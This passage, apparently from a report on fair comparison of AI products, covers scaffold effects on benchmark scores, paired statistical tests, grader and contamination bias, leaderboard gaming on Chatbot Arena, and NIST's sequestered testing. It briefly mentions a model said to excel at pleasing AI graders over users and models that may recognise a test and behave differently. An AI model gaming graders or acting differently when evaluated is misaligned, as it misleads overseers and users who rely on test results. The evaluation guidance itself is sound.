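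The adapter score is more useful to a company that will use OpenAI's own interface, and the standard score to one that plans to run any model in its own simple software. ARC Prize now publishes both, clearly labelled. This is a good remedy as long as readers compare only scores from the same setup or each model's best score.

The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far ("harness" is another word for scaffold). With the same kind of settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% in OpenAI's July experiment, though on the public games, so those settings alone can't explain most of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%. But other scaffolds can make a larger difference. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. Their scaffold has the model write each game's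 rules as a program and test them against what happens. The score is somewhat inflated because the team used a higher effort setting to rerun every game that scored below 80, then kept the better result.

### Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied how far such problems extend beyond one test. They analysed 30,859 runs on 22 sets of tasks, and their main data covered nine of these sets, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They use "reliability" to describe a ranking rather than a system. A ranking is more reliable the more closely the measured differences match those that would appear if testing covered all similar tasks and scaffolds.

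They used generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and others developed for measurements of people. It divides the variation in scores among its sources and then calculates which kind of extra testing would help most. To rank models on one set of tasks, with n tasks and s scaffolds, the reliability is

M / (M + T/n + S/s + E/(n × s))

M is the variance of the lasting differences between models. T measures how much a model's advantage depends on the task, S measures how much it depends on the scaffold, and E is the remaining variation. The formula omits the effect of a scaffold that helps every model equally, because it doesn't change their order.

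Suppose M is 1, T is 2, S is 1 and E is 3.3.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability of the model ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.87 |

With two scaffolds, adding tasks can't raise the reliability above 0.67, because it doesn't reduce S/s. Spreading the original 100 runs over ten scaffolds raises it more than running ten times as many tasks.

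If the evaluator wants to rank complete systems instead, a model that works especially well with its scaffold deserves credit for it. Differences due to the scaffold are then part of what the evaluator is measuring. The same data can therefore give a reliable ranking of systems but a poor one of models. Across the nine main sets of tasks, Hardy and colleagues estimated reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 for systems and 0.15 to 0.84 for models.

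The estimated agreement between model rankings from two scaffolds, using the same models and tasks, ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web (web tasks) to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard (scientific programming tasks). Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153 on Online-Mind2Web, and by at most about 0.10 on any of the nine task sets. Changing the scaffold could also change which tasks a system solved without raising its overall score.

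These estimates are rough because each set had results from only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for agreement on Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. The high figures for systems can also give a buyer too much confidence, because a ranking that includes both very strong and very weak systems can be reliable overall while giving little information about the order of two neighbours. In the combined analysis of models, many neighbours had close to an even chance of being in either order. An insurer choosing between two good products therefore still has to compare them directly.

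People who want to rank models should test each one in several scaffolds. If the ranking should cover many kinds of work, they should also spread the tasks over several benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues project that this would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75 with the same number of tasks. They estimate that 14 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144, while running all nine in full costs more than $47,000. The insurer has only one kind of work, so it gains little from tasks outside it.

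### Comparing results task by task

Suppose an evaluator gives products A and B the same 1,000 documents. Both products will often fail on the same difficult ones, so a paired comparison looks only at the documents on which their results differ.

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 800 | 60 |
| A wrong | 40 | 100 |

A reads 86% correctly and B 84%. If the evaluator treats these as independent scores, the standard error of the difference is

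√(0.86 × 0.14/1,000 + 0.84 × 0.16/1,000) = 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −1.1 to 5.1 points, so B could easily be the better product.

But the 900 documents on which both succeeded or both failed say nothing about which product is better. If A and B were equally good, each of the other 100 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test compares the actual split with what coin tosses would produce:

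z = (60 − 40) / √(60 + 40) = 2

If the products are equally good, a z value beyond 1.96 in either direction has less than a 5% chance of occurring. The paired standard error is 1.0 point, and the interval for A's lead runs from just above 0 to 4 points. The lead is therefore barely detectable by this test, but an exact calculation gives a 5.7% chance of a split at least this uneven, slightly above the usual threshold. With 2,000 documents and the same proportions, z would be 2.8, which would remove most of the doubt, though the lead would still not be detectable with the independent calculation.

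Pairing helps most when the products share many failures. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a product that misreads 1 document in 1,000 from one that misreads 2, the evaluator needs about 24,000 documents if the products never misread the same ones. If the better product misreads only documents that the other also misreads, about 8,000 are enough. Both numbers exceed the 2,995 clean documents needed to show that a product is within the insurer's limit, so it is often easier to show that two products are both good enough than to show which is better.

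If the evaluator runs each document several times, the calculation should use each product's average on that document. It should also treat documents from the same customer as a group. Five manufacturers give ten pairs to compare, and a simple way to keep the total risk of a false difference below 5% is to test each pair at the 0.5% significance level.

### Rankings that depend on use

A system can lead in a well-run comparison and still be the wrong choice for a particular buyer. For example, system A might correctly read 99% of printed documents and 70% of handwritten ones, while system B correctly reads 95% of printed documents and 90% of handwritten ones.

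| Printed share of documents | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96.1% | 94.5% |
| 83.3% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| 50% | 84.5% | 92.5% |

A is better for an insurer whose mail is 90% printed, and B is better for one whose mail is half handwritten. The ranking changes when five in six documents are printed. A report for several buyers should therefore give the results for each region and this crossover point instead of naming a winner, so that each buyer can apply its own operational profile. For a buyer whose printed share varies between 75% and 90%, neither system is better across the whole range.

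The ranking can also reverse if some mistakes cost more than others. When 90% of documents are printed, A makes fewer mistakes than B in total but more on handwriting. If misreading a handwritten document costs more than 1.8 times as much as misreading a printed one, B is cheaper. An insurer that can sort its mail could also buy both products and send print to A and handwriting to B. With the same mix of documents, this would give 98.1% accuracy, which is better than either product alone.

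Weights also matter when a buyer scores products on several qualities. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes how a global bank compared ten platforms for building AI agents. A panel rated each platform on nine qualities, such as planning, memory and ease of use. Microsoft and Writer tied at 63.0 out of 90 when all the qualities counted equally, but Writer led by 63.7 to 61.1 when the weights favoured ease of use and tools. The platforms fell into three tiers, and none changed tier under any of the three sets of weights tried, so the bank could rely on the tiers more than on the exact order.

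### Test items that favour one manufacturer

An exam question shows differential item functioning if equally able people from different groups have different chances of getting it right. For example, a mathematics question about cricket scores may be harder for students who have never seen the game. An item in an AI test can similarly favour one manufacturer's systems over equally able ones from another.

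To look for such items, the evaluator sorts systems into bands by their scores on all the other items, then compares the manufacturers within each band. The invented results below are for one item.

| Score on the other items | A's systems correct | B's systems correct |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| High | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In the low band, the odds of success are 6 to 4 for A's systems and 3 to 7 for B's, so A's odds are 3.5 times as high. In the high band, A's odds are 3.9 times as high. The Mantel-Haenszel method, a standard way to combine the bands, gives a combined ratio of 3.6. Even with 40 systems, a gap this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Systems from one manufacturer also resemble each other, which weakens the evidence further. Testing groups of items that share a feature is usually better than testing single items.

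The insurer has only two products, but it can still look for groups of documents on which the gap between them is unusual. Suppose each product reads 90% of the documents correctly in most groups, but on 100 forms that customers completed in software from A's manufacturer, A reads 97 correctly and B reads 80. If many of the insurer's customers use that software, A's advantage is real and should count. If the evaluator included the forms only because they were easy to obtain, the evaluator should reduce their share of the test to their share of actual use, which may be zero.

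Someone who doesn't know which product benefits should make this decision. Removing every item that shows a difference would hide real strengths, such as A's advantage on print in the earlier example.

The way an evaluator selects items can make a comparison between manufacturers' systems unfair. This may have happened in Humanity's First Exam, which kept prompts that a panel of models had failed, because the panel included more models from some manufacturers than from others. To avoid this, an evaluator can select items without looking at any system's results, or give each manufacturer's models an equal part in the selection.

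### Graders that favour their own maker

A program can grade readings of the insurer's documents by comparing them with the correct contents. Summaries and letters have no single correct answer, so evaluators often use a language model to grade them. That model may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, and it may accept mistakes that it would also make. Both tendencies favour products from its own manufacturer.

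Suppose two products are each right on 90% of tasks, and A's manufacturer also made the grader. The grader rejects 1% of correct answers from either product, but it accepts 30% of A's wrong answers and only 10% of B's. The measured scores are

A: 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 92.1%

B: 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 90.1%

Product A appears to lead by two points although the two products are equally good. A paired test can't correct this bias, and with enough tasks the false lead will be statistically significant. Using the same grader for both products doesn't remove the bias either, so comparable grading also requires checking the grader.

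The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends validating automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. In a comparison, the evaluator has to do this separately for each product and without showing people which product wrote which answer. If the sample shows that a grader accepts a share a of a product's wrong answers and rejects a share r of its correct ones, the corrected score is

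(measured score − a) / (1 − a − r)

This gives 90% for both products in the example. But a random sample of 200 answers from each product would contain only about 20 wrong ones, too few to measure a precisely. When answers are short, the evaluator can save work by having people grade only the tasks where the products' answers differ. If both products returned the same date, both answers should get the same grade, so that task can't affect the lead.

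The network also suggests using several graders and measuring how often they agree. Graders should ideally come from manufacturers whose products are not being compared. Even these graders can share a weakness that a product exploits. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

An answer key can have a similar bias. If the insurer's clerks made the key by correcting the output of A's older software, they will have overlooked some of its mistakes. The key then marks A as correct when it repeats those mistakes and B as wrong when it reads the document correctly. Clerks should type the key from the original document, at least for every document on which the products disagree.

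### Unequal limits on cost and time

Many systems do better when they have more time or computing power, so a comparison can favour whichever product was given more. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's index at its maximum effort setting, but Mowshowitz notes that the leading models tie when it runs one setting lower.

Evaluators don't always test models at the same number of settings. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels on each setup, but it had tested Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 at only one. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes this to a short testing window. Comparing the best of six results with a single result favors the model that has six.

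Higher effort does not always cost more. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort and 35.2% for $49,791 with reasoning turned off. Spending limits can also exclude systems from a comparison. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* at one time showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and all twelve GPT-6 Astra runs cost more than that.

The evaluator should therefore test each product at several settings and plot its reliability against its cost and speed. The insurer can then compare products at a cost and speed it would accept, such as 5 cents and 30 seconds per document. A token limit would be less fair because the pipeline may not use tokens. The evaluator should also record timeouts and refusals separately from misreadings.

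A single number that combines cost and accuracy can leave out important information. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) proposes cost per success, the total cost divided by the number of successful tasks. In a test of six older agents, the most accurate one succeeded on 74.1% of tasks at $5.12 per task, and another succeeded on 70.3% at $0.27 per task. Their costs per success were therefore about $6.91 and $0.38. This measure includes the price of failed attempts, but not the damage they cause.

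Suppose one product charges 4 cents per document and misreads 5 in 1,000, while another charges 1 cent and misreads 15 in 1,000. The second costs about a quarter as much per correctly read document. But if each misreading costs the insurer $5 to correct, the total cost per document is 6.5 cents for the first product and 8.5 cents for the second.

### Help before the test

Manufacturers may receive different amounts of help before a test. In the bank's comparison, its innovation laboratory helped the companies prepare, and the panel then scored live demonstrations. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the scores describe what the platforms could do with this help, not what a customer would get without it.

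The scores from the demonstrations also seem to have reflected presentation. Products that scored well on one quality scored well on nearly all. Eight of the nine qualities had a rank correlation of at least 0.93 with the total, though there is little reason to expect qualities such as memory and support for open standards to correlate so closely. Ali and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every score. Some companies may instead have built better products in every respect. The individual ratings might have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the bank had not kept them.

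Ali and colleagues recommend that buyers run the tests themselves, using their own equipment and fixed tasks, and judge each product by records of what it did rather than by a presentation. The insurer should also give every manufacturer the same practice documents and preparation time, and share its answer to any manufacturer's question with all of them.

Practice documents must be separate from the test documents. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts for A on the same 200 documents, and each prompt gives A a 90% chance of reading any document correctly. The best prompt will score about 94% by luck alone. If B is equally good but gets only one prompt, A will appear to lead by about 4 points. The network calls tuning on the test data one of the most common and consequential mistakes of this kind. As a rough starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest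 for the final result, although a large collection needs a smaller share for tuning. Separate data removes the false lead, but the evaluator should also try the same number of prompts for both products, because otherwise B may be less likely to get a prompt that suits it.

### Changes of version during a comparison

A manufacturer can change a product halfway through a comparison without telling the evaluator. A model can also behave differently under the same name when another company runs it, because that company may compress the model or reduce the amount of text it can handle. The network advises evaluators to record the version, the provider and all settings, and to run a small trial before the main test and compare its results with published scores.

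Where possible, the contract should require the manufacturer to keep one version available until the comparison ends. The evaluator should also send each document to both products on the same day. If the evaluator tested A in January and B in March, B might benefit from two months of updates.

Manufacturers will still make some changes without announcing them, so the evaluator can rerun a fixed set of documents at intervals to detect them. Suppose two runs on the same day give different readings for 5 of 500 documents. This difference shows how much the product varies when it hasn't changed. If a run a month later differs from the original on 20 documents, the product has probably changed, even if its accuracy is the same. The evaluator can keep the paired results from before the change, but the new version needs its own test.

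## Testing many manufacturers' systems on data they have not seen

A manufacturer that knew the test documents in advance can have an advantage even when every product is tested with the same documents, settings and grader. Sequestered data, which manufacturers cannot see before or after the test, removes most of this advantage, but it also makes the test harder for others to check.

### What a manufacturer gains from knowing the test

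The crudest advantage is contamination, which occurs when a system has trained on the test items. Suppose a product reads 90% of unfamiliar documents correctly, and its training data included 300 of the insurer's 1,000 test documents. If it reads those 300 perfectly, its expected score is

0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 90% = 93%

A product that reads 92% of documents correctly and has seen none of the test would rank below a worse competitor that scored higher because it had seen some of the test. This can happen without cheating, because language models learn from huge collections of web text, which may include the questions from any benchmark published online.

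An evaluator who suspects contamination can write new items of the same kind and compare the results. If one product's score falls from 93% to 90% on the new items while its competitors' scores stay the same, its training data probably included some of the old items. The new items must be as hard as the old ones, which is easier to ensure with insurance forms than with puzzles.

A manufacturer can also tune a product to a test without having any of the test items. If all the insurer's test forms are straight scans with the date in the top right corner, a product tuned to look for the date there will do well on the test but fail when a customer photographs a form sideways. New test documents won't reveal this weakness if they are also straight scans with the date in the same place.

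### The best of twenty attempts

Even a manufacturer that knows nothing about the test can raise its score by entering many times and publishing only the best result. Suppose it enters several variants of a product, each of which would read 95% of all documents correctly. On a test of 1,000 documents, the standard error of each score is

√(0.95 × 0.05/1,000) = 0.0069

or 0.7 percentage points. The expected lead of the best variant over the true value depends on the number of variants.

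| Variants entered | Expected lead of the best, in standard errors | Expected published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 95.4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 95.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 96.1% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 96.3% |

With 20 variants, the manufacturer can expect to publish a score of 96.3% for a product that actually reads 95%. About two times in three, that product would outscore a competitor's single entry that actually reads 96%.

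These figures assume that luck affects each variant separately. If all 20 variants misread mostly the same documents, their scores will differ less and the gain will be smaller. Using ten times as many documents also reduces the gain, to about a third. The simplest remedy, as with prompts tuned on practice documents, is to test the winning variant again on new documents.

### Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about such advantages concerns Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models that later became LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The ranking comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which works like the Rasch model with an opponent in place of a task. On the usual scale, a model whose score is d points higher than its opponent's wins with probability

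1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some companies tested many variants privately and published a score only for the one they released. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers saw no private variants from academic laboratories. Several of them disclosed that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

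They also entered two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It attributes the gap between the identical copies to statistical noise, which is correct, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But a company that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from that noise.

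The two sides also disagree about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and it estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

A rough calculation supports a figure much closer to LMArena's. Between equal opponents, one percentage point in the share of wins corresponds to about 7 points on the leaderboard. After 1,000 votes, ignoring ties, the standard error of that share is 1.6 percentage points, or about 11 points on the leaderboard. The best of 20 equal variants would on average score 1.87 standard errors, or about 20 points, too high. After 3,000 votes the excess would be about 12 points. That is small compared with 100, but four models ranked between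 the identical copies, which were only 17 points apart.

If the variants differ in quality, some of the gain from choosing the highest-scoring one is real. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and luck adds a standard error of 11. The best of 20 will appear about 43 points better than the average variant, and about 33 of those points are real and 10 are luck. LMArena argues that helping companies find their best model is a good thing. That is reasonable, but "best" here means most popular with the Arena's visitors, and a competitor that enters only one variant has no chance to choose among several.

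### Tuning to the Arena's voters

The companies that tested most also received the most data about what voters ask and like. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Old requests help companies prepare for new ones, because 7.3% of the requests in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

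To measure the value of Arena data, researchers trained three versions of a small model on data mixes that were 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena visitors, and also tested the versions on MMLU, which measures academic knowledge.

| Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Correct on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
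| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The share of wins more than doubled, while academic knowledge did not improve. However, a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, and LMArena objects that the result is therefore no evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard rankings correlate at 98.6% with the Arena's own, but that correlation might not hold for a model trained on this kind of data. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn a test's format and style, but weaker evidence of how many places it would gain among human voters.

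Meta's Llama 4 also showed that the model tested may differ from the model on sale. The Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the published results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A buyer therefore can't get all the published results from any one model.

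Retiring models can also distort the ranking, because the mix of requests changes over time. Russian, for example, rose from 1% of requests in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that left the Arena before then keeps a score that reflects the earlier mix. Singh and colleagues simulated four models with different strengths on two kinds of task, and found that retiring one halfway through changed the order of all four. They counted 205 models that the Arena had in effect stopped testing, only 47 of which it had publicly listed. Retirement affected 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of the others.

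### What the Arena changed

The Arena first defended itself by saying that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that this reply did not address the paper's point that a company can still test many variants and then release the one that scored highest. In its longer response, LMArena said that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and applied to every company.

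In May 2025, LMArena (2025) promised to mark a model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived if the company had tested more than 10 models in parallel before release. It also promised to publish a list of retired models. The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) drops the threshold of 10, so the score of any model that voters tested anonymously before its release is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that offers a model on the Arena before general release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model.

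New votes are the right way to correct for luck, as long as they replace the old ones. If the Arena instead adds 2,000 new votes to the original 1,000, a score that was 20 points too high through luck will still be about 7 points too high.

Singh and colleagues had asked the Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit each company to a stated number of variants, such as three at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, still allows several private variants, lets companies withdraw them, and gives companies conversation data from the tests. Companies can therefore keep learning what the Arena's voters prefer, and readers can't see how many attempts preceded a published score.

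### Face recognition software at NIST

NIST, the US standards agency, has for years tested face recognition software from many manufacturers on photographs that the developers cannot see, so they have much less opportunity to prepare. The tests are free and open to developers worldwide.

Developers send NIST pre-compiled software libraries, which NIST can run without reading the source code. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, the instructions for one of the tests, requires developers to wrap their software in a published interface, check it with NIST's validation package and send it in encrypted form. For verification, the software has to turn a photograph into a template, which is a list of numbers that only the developer needs to understand, and compare two templates to produce a similarity score. One version of NIST's specification allows 1.5 seconds on a single processor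 core for each photograph, which restricts what developers can build but is still a rule about performance.

Similarity scores from different algorithms are not comparable. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Patrick Grother (2026) gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from IDEMIA scored the pair 6,803.72 and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision scored it 0.4118. Both scores are strong matches. A 2014 algorithm from NEC scored the pair 0.562, higher than Paravision's, but failed to match the photographs.

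NIST solves this by setting each algorithm's threshold so that all the algorithms have the same false match rate, meaning they wrongly match photographs of different people equally often, for example once in a million comparisons. NIST then compares their false non-match rates, or how often each algorithm fails to match two photographs of the same person.

Developers have few chances to pick a lucky result. In its main tests, NIST accepts one submission from each participant every four months, compared with Meta's 27 private variants in a single month. The NIST specification also requires developers to number their libraries from 000 in the order they send them. The name ROC_020 should therefore mean that the company ROC has submitted up to 21 versions, which is some indication of how much practice it has had.

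### What the face recognition tests found

The best-known results concern differences between groups of people. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US police records, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. With good photographs from immigration applications, these rates were highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. A number of algorithms from China, however, had low rates for East Asian faces. Rates were also higher for women than for men, and higher for children and old people than for the middle-aged. False non-match rates differed much less, usually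 by a factor of less than 3.

Most users set one threshold for everybody, so an algorithm that meets its target false match rate on average can far exceed it for one group. Grother and colleagues also found identification algorithms with no detectable difference in false matches between groups. The problem was therefore common but avoidable, and a buyer could look up which products had it. Grother and colleagues also advise owners to test their algorithm on their own photographs.

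The 2019 error rates are out of date, but differences between demographic groups remain. Grother's 2026 talk includes results for one Innovatrics algorithm, with a threshold meant to give one false match in about 33,000 comparisons. The algorithm wrongly matched two men aged 20 to 35 about once in 24,000 comparisons if both were born in Poland, and about once in 1,550 if both were born in Ghana. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false match rates can differ between groups even when the photographs are good, for instance because the training data contained too few people from a group. False non-matches depend heavily on how the photographs are taken, and can result from poor lighting of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height.

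The March 2026 results covered more than 350 algorithms for comparing two photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Products from QazSmartVision, Paravision, Cloudwalk and Innovatrics were among the most accurate. An algorithm from Iris ID, which ranked 112th at best, failed to match about 1 in 93 pairs of border photographs of the same person at a false match rate of one in a million. ROC's new algorithm ranked fourth on police photographs, fifth on border photographs and fourteenth when one of the faces was turned well to the side.

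Because there are so many categories, several companies can truthfully advertise a top result. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm had achieved "top performance" in NIST's test of searching a large collection of faces. A buyer should check which photographs a company's ranking is based on. Grother stresses that the tests are not a certification.

He also says in his talk that a face search will always succeed within a certain domain, where the buyer uses a leading recent algorithm, the person is in the database, and the photograph is fairly recent, unmanipulated and of reasonable quality. Even then he lists exceptions, such as twins. Outside this domain, software may fail in the more dangerous way, such as by giving a high similarity score to two very small, blurred pictures of different people.

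### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina, so many health services photograph patients' eyes regularly and have trained people grade the pictures. Several manufacturers sell software to identify which patients need further attention. Two large studies compared such products on images from existing screening services.

*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven algorithms from five companies on 311,604 images from 23,724 US veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. Each algorithm analysed every image, regardless of quality. The published results do not show which company made which algorithm.

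Sensitivity, the share of patients with disease needing referral whom the software identifies, ranged from 51% to 86% when measured against the veterans' original grades. On a smaller set that experts had graded again, most of the algorithms did no better than the service's human graders. These results helped show how widely products for the same job can differ, but a hospital couldn't use them to choose one because the products weren't named.

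In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka and colleagues (2025) report a larger comparison in England's national screening programme. Products from eight manufacturers analysed about 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London, without access to the human grades. Sensitivity ranged from 83.7% to 98.7% for all disease needing referral, and from 95.8% to 99.5% for the most advanced form.

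The products differed far more in false alarms, flagging between 4.3% and 61.4% of patients with no visible disease. Ranking them by sensitivity alone would be misleading, because software that flagged every patient would have perfect sensitivity but save no work.

Sensitivity to serious disease was largely consistent across age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation. False alarm rates were less consistent, differing between patient groups by 0.5 to 44 percentage points depending on the product. A product could therefore save much less work than its overall result implies in a clinic whose patients differ from the average.

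The products in the English study look considerably better than those in the American study, but we can't tell from this comparison how much the technology improved in four years, because the patients, cameras, graders and participating companies all differed.

### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July, NIST began to apply the same approach to a wider range of tasks by launching the AI Technology Evaluation, or AITE (NIST, 2026). A data provider contributes a task and an original dataset that others cannot access, and learns how leading models perform on it. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data.

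The track for data providers is more relevant to the insurer, which could contribute a set of letters with their correct contents and leave NIST to run the comparison. The insurer might have to wait, because NIST plans to accept very few new tests in the first of four phases and to choose them by how easy and useful they would be to add. NIST eventually aims to have hundreds of tests.

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* is open to any model that works with its interface, and NIST promises to protect both data and models as controlled government information. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, results for all submitted systems appear with the name of the submitting organisation. If NIST follows this rule, companies won't be able to hide their lower-scoring systems, as they can on the Arena.

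The programme started with three tasks that combine text and images. NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives scores for the only model available at launch, an openly available one from autumn 2025 that NIST calls "Example Model 1". Lower scores are better on all three tasks.

| Task | Trials | Measure | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify measurements of quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
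| Decide whether software has identified genetic variants correctly | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549–0.572) |
| Decide whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Weighted cost of errors | 0.069 (0.031–0.104) |

The genetics result is worse than the 0.5 that a program would score by always giving the same answer, since the measure averages the rates of the two possible kinds of error. The quantum dot result may be similarly poor. If NIST averages the squared error over the three possible states, a program that always gave each state a one-third chance would score no worse than 0.22. The public safety score is hard to interpret without the weights for missed events and false alarms.

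NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* scheduled the evaluation period for outside models to begin in August 2026. In mid-August, the results page still listed only the example model, and one old model can't show whether current systems are better or how manufacturers compare. NIST also warns against expecting results on so few tasks to carry over to new ones.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check a hidden test for errors. Researchers had to remove 24 faulty tasks from τ-bench and almost half the families from a draft of Humanity's First Exam, and similar faults in a hidden test could survive for years. Grother notes that in NIST's searches of 12 million sequestered police photographs, some apparent false matches are correct, because the records wrongly list one person under two identities.

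An evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing a few sample items, letting an independent auditor examine the rest, and investigating items on which all the best systems are marked wrong. It can also release old items once it has replaced them. These measures don't remove the need to trust the evaluator, which also has to keep its staff from passing items to a manufacturer.

Hidden data is expensive to replace, so evaluators tend to keep using it. The veterans' images dated from 2006 to 2018, and clinics may have changed their cameras since then. Repeated use also gradually reveals a hidden test, even if the manufacturer sees only its system's total score. A manufacturer that is allowed to enter as often as it likes can change one feature at a time and keep whatever raises the score. NIST's limit of one submission every four months slows this considerably.

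Participation is usually voluntary, so a ranking includes only the companies that expected to benefit. Lee and colleagues approached 23 companies for the study of veterans, and five took part. The products that stayed out may be worse than those that entered, and a buyer should not assume that they are similar. Companies can also enter something they don't sell. Grother and colleagues caution that the algorithms in their 2019 study were prototypes and not necessarily available as finished products. The insurer can make participation a condition of bidding and require in the contract that the tested version is the one it receives. (Neither hidden data nor such a contract would stop a system that recognises a test and behaves differently in it.)

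Test questions are hardest to keep secret when a model runs only on its manufacturer's servers. NIST runs face recognition software on its own computers, so the test photographs never leave them. To test a model behind an API, the evaluator has to send every question to the company being tested. Singh and colleagues note that companies that serve their own models to the Arena can collect all the requests those models receive. Running the private part of Humanity's Last Exam on such a model exposes its questions in the same way. The company does not receive the correct answers, but it can pay people to work them out before it trains the next version.

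A contract can forbid the company to keep or study the questions, but a breach would be hard for the evaluator to detect. The company could also install its model on computers that the evaluator controls, which protects the questions better but requires the company to trust the evaluator with its most valuable property. Otherwise, the evaluator has to assume that a question is no longer hidden once it has been used, and write new ones for every round.

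The insurer is unusually well placed to test products on unseen data, because every month it receives about 10,000 documents that no manufacturer has seen. It can give all the products the same new documents, which allows a paired comparison, and use different documents in the next test.

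## What outputs alone cannot show

A hidden test stops manufacturers from preparing for particular documents, but the evaluator still learns only what a system did with those documents. Critics of black-box tests object that some failures are too rare to appear in any sample, that conditions change after the test, that a system's behaviour may depend on a feature that no test document had, and that a model may detect that it is being tested. Looking inside the system helps with only some of these problems.

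### Four ways a good result can mislead

Rare failures are hard to test for mainly when the claim is very demanding. The insurer can collect the 2,995 documents it needs to test its limit of 1 misreading in 1,000, but nobody can collect enough flights to test a limit of one crash in a billion hours.

Changed conditions weaken all earlier evidence about a system, including evidence from inspecting its internals. An engineer who had read every line of the insurer's software would still not know that the insurer was about to launch a mobile app. Only checks during use can show how the system handles the documents that arrive after the launch.

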